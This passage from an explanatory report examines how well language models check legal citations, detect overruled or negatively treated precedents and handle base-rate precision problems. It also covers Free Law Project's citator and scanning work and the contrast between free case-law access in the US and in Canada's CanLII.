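
Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more suspicious in general rather than better at telling good citations from bad. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms tripled. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages but flagged only one point more of the sound citations. Reasoning, by contrast, raised GPT-5.4's recall with the normal prompt from 48.5% to 59.8% while slightly reducing its false alarms.

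Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. A neighboring page can support the same sentence, and judges and lawyers sometimes cite the wrong page. Three legal analysts who labeled a small sample agreed with the key 84% to 88% of the time.

The base-rate problem is worse for this kind of check. Suppose 5% of the citations in a set of briefs point to a page that doesn't support them. At its measured rates for briefs, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would catch 41 of the 50 bad citations in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 137 sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch 27 and wrongly flag 51. Precision would be 23% for GPT-5.4 and 35% for Claude.

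### Checking whether a case is still good law

A case can pass every step so far and still have been overruled. CourtListener doesn't record whether a precedent is still good law, so a checker built on it can't identify overruled cases without reading later decisions.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions and asked which earlier cases each one had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them for 73% of the 236 decisions and GPT-5 for 71%. GPT-5 did so for 82% of decisions since 1954 but only 35% of the 17 from before 1882. When the researchers instead named the overruled case and asked for confirmation, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly only 42% of the time and mostly replied "unknown".

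Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher detection rate in Free Law Project's experiment, but the tasks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The rate was probably higher partly because the model read only the sentences around each citation, while the decisions in this test had a median length of 17,600 words. A checker would probably do better if it first found the relevant passage.

Overruling is the simplest kind of negative treatment. Later courts also criticize a case, decline to follow it, or distinguish it by finding that it doesn't apply to different facts. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested how well models could classify 239 negative treatments that a legal expert had labeled. The best result was 79% with five broad categories (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 68% with finer ones (GPT-5-mini). Gemini missed 9 of the 30 cases that a later court had overruled or otherwise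 invalidated.

Nearly all the examples were negative because they came from cases that commercial citators had flagged. Only ten were neutral, and Gemini recognized five of those. Most citations in ordinary judgments are neutral, so a citator that misread even a small share of them as negative would produce so many false warnings that the real ones would be hard to find. Commercial citators are also an imperfect standard, since Demir and Canbaz cite earlier comparisons in which these citators missed or mislabeled a substantial share of negative treatments.

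Free Law Project is preparing a larger test for its free citator. Gao's *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (2025) reports that volunteers had read more than 7,600 citations in Supreme Court cases by September 2025. At least two people review each case, and a third decides when they disagree. The project has an "Ambiguous" label for treatments the experts can't agree on and an "Unverifiable" label for predictions without solid evidence, which gives the software a way to abstain. In *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025), Free Law Project promised to launch the citator in 2026. In *Volunteers Needed*, Reitman asked for help from November 23 to December 1 with an unnamed new resource, and none of the posts listed with that request announces a finished citator.

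### Who can look up a case

American judgments are in the public domain, but no free service has them all. The federal courts' records system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a query. People without lawyers are therefore the least able to check the citations a chatbot gives them. The gap also affected Demir and Canbaz's research, because CourtListener, a free service, supplied the text of only 239 of the 329 decisions they needed.

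In April 2026, Free Law Project announced that it would scan printed reports of decisions from 2018 onward, according to Legaltech News' *Free Law Project Announces Initiative to Add Digitized Scans of Case Law* (2026). Price's *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law* (2026) reported a goal of 2.5 million pages by the fall. The scans should also supply page numbers for checking pinpoint citations, but they won't add decisions that never appeared in print.

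Canada has a single free database, CanLII, which its law societies maintain through a nonprofit. It covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In 2025, an Ontario human rights tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues point out that American courts can't reasonably assume that checking is this easy.

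With better database coverage, a failed lookup is much stronger evidence that a citation is fabricated. If a database lacked 1% of real cases instead of 10%, the simple checker's precision in the 1.23% row above would rise from 11% to about 55%. For now, Canadians have to run these searches by hand. When Liu and colleagues wrote their blog post, CanLII did not allow automated agents to use its database.
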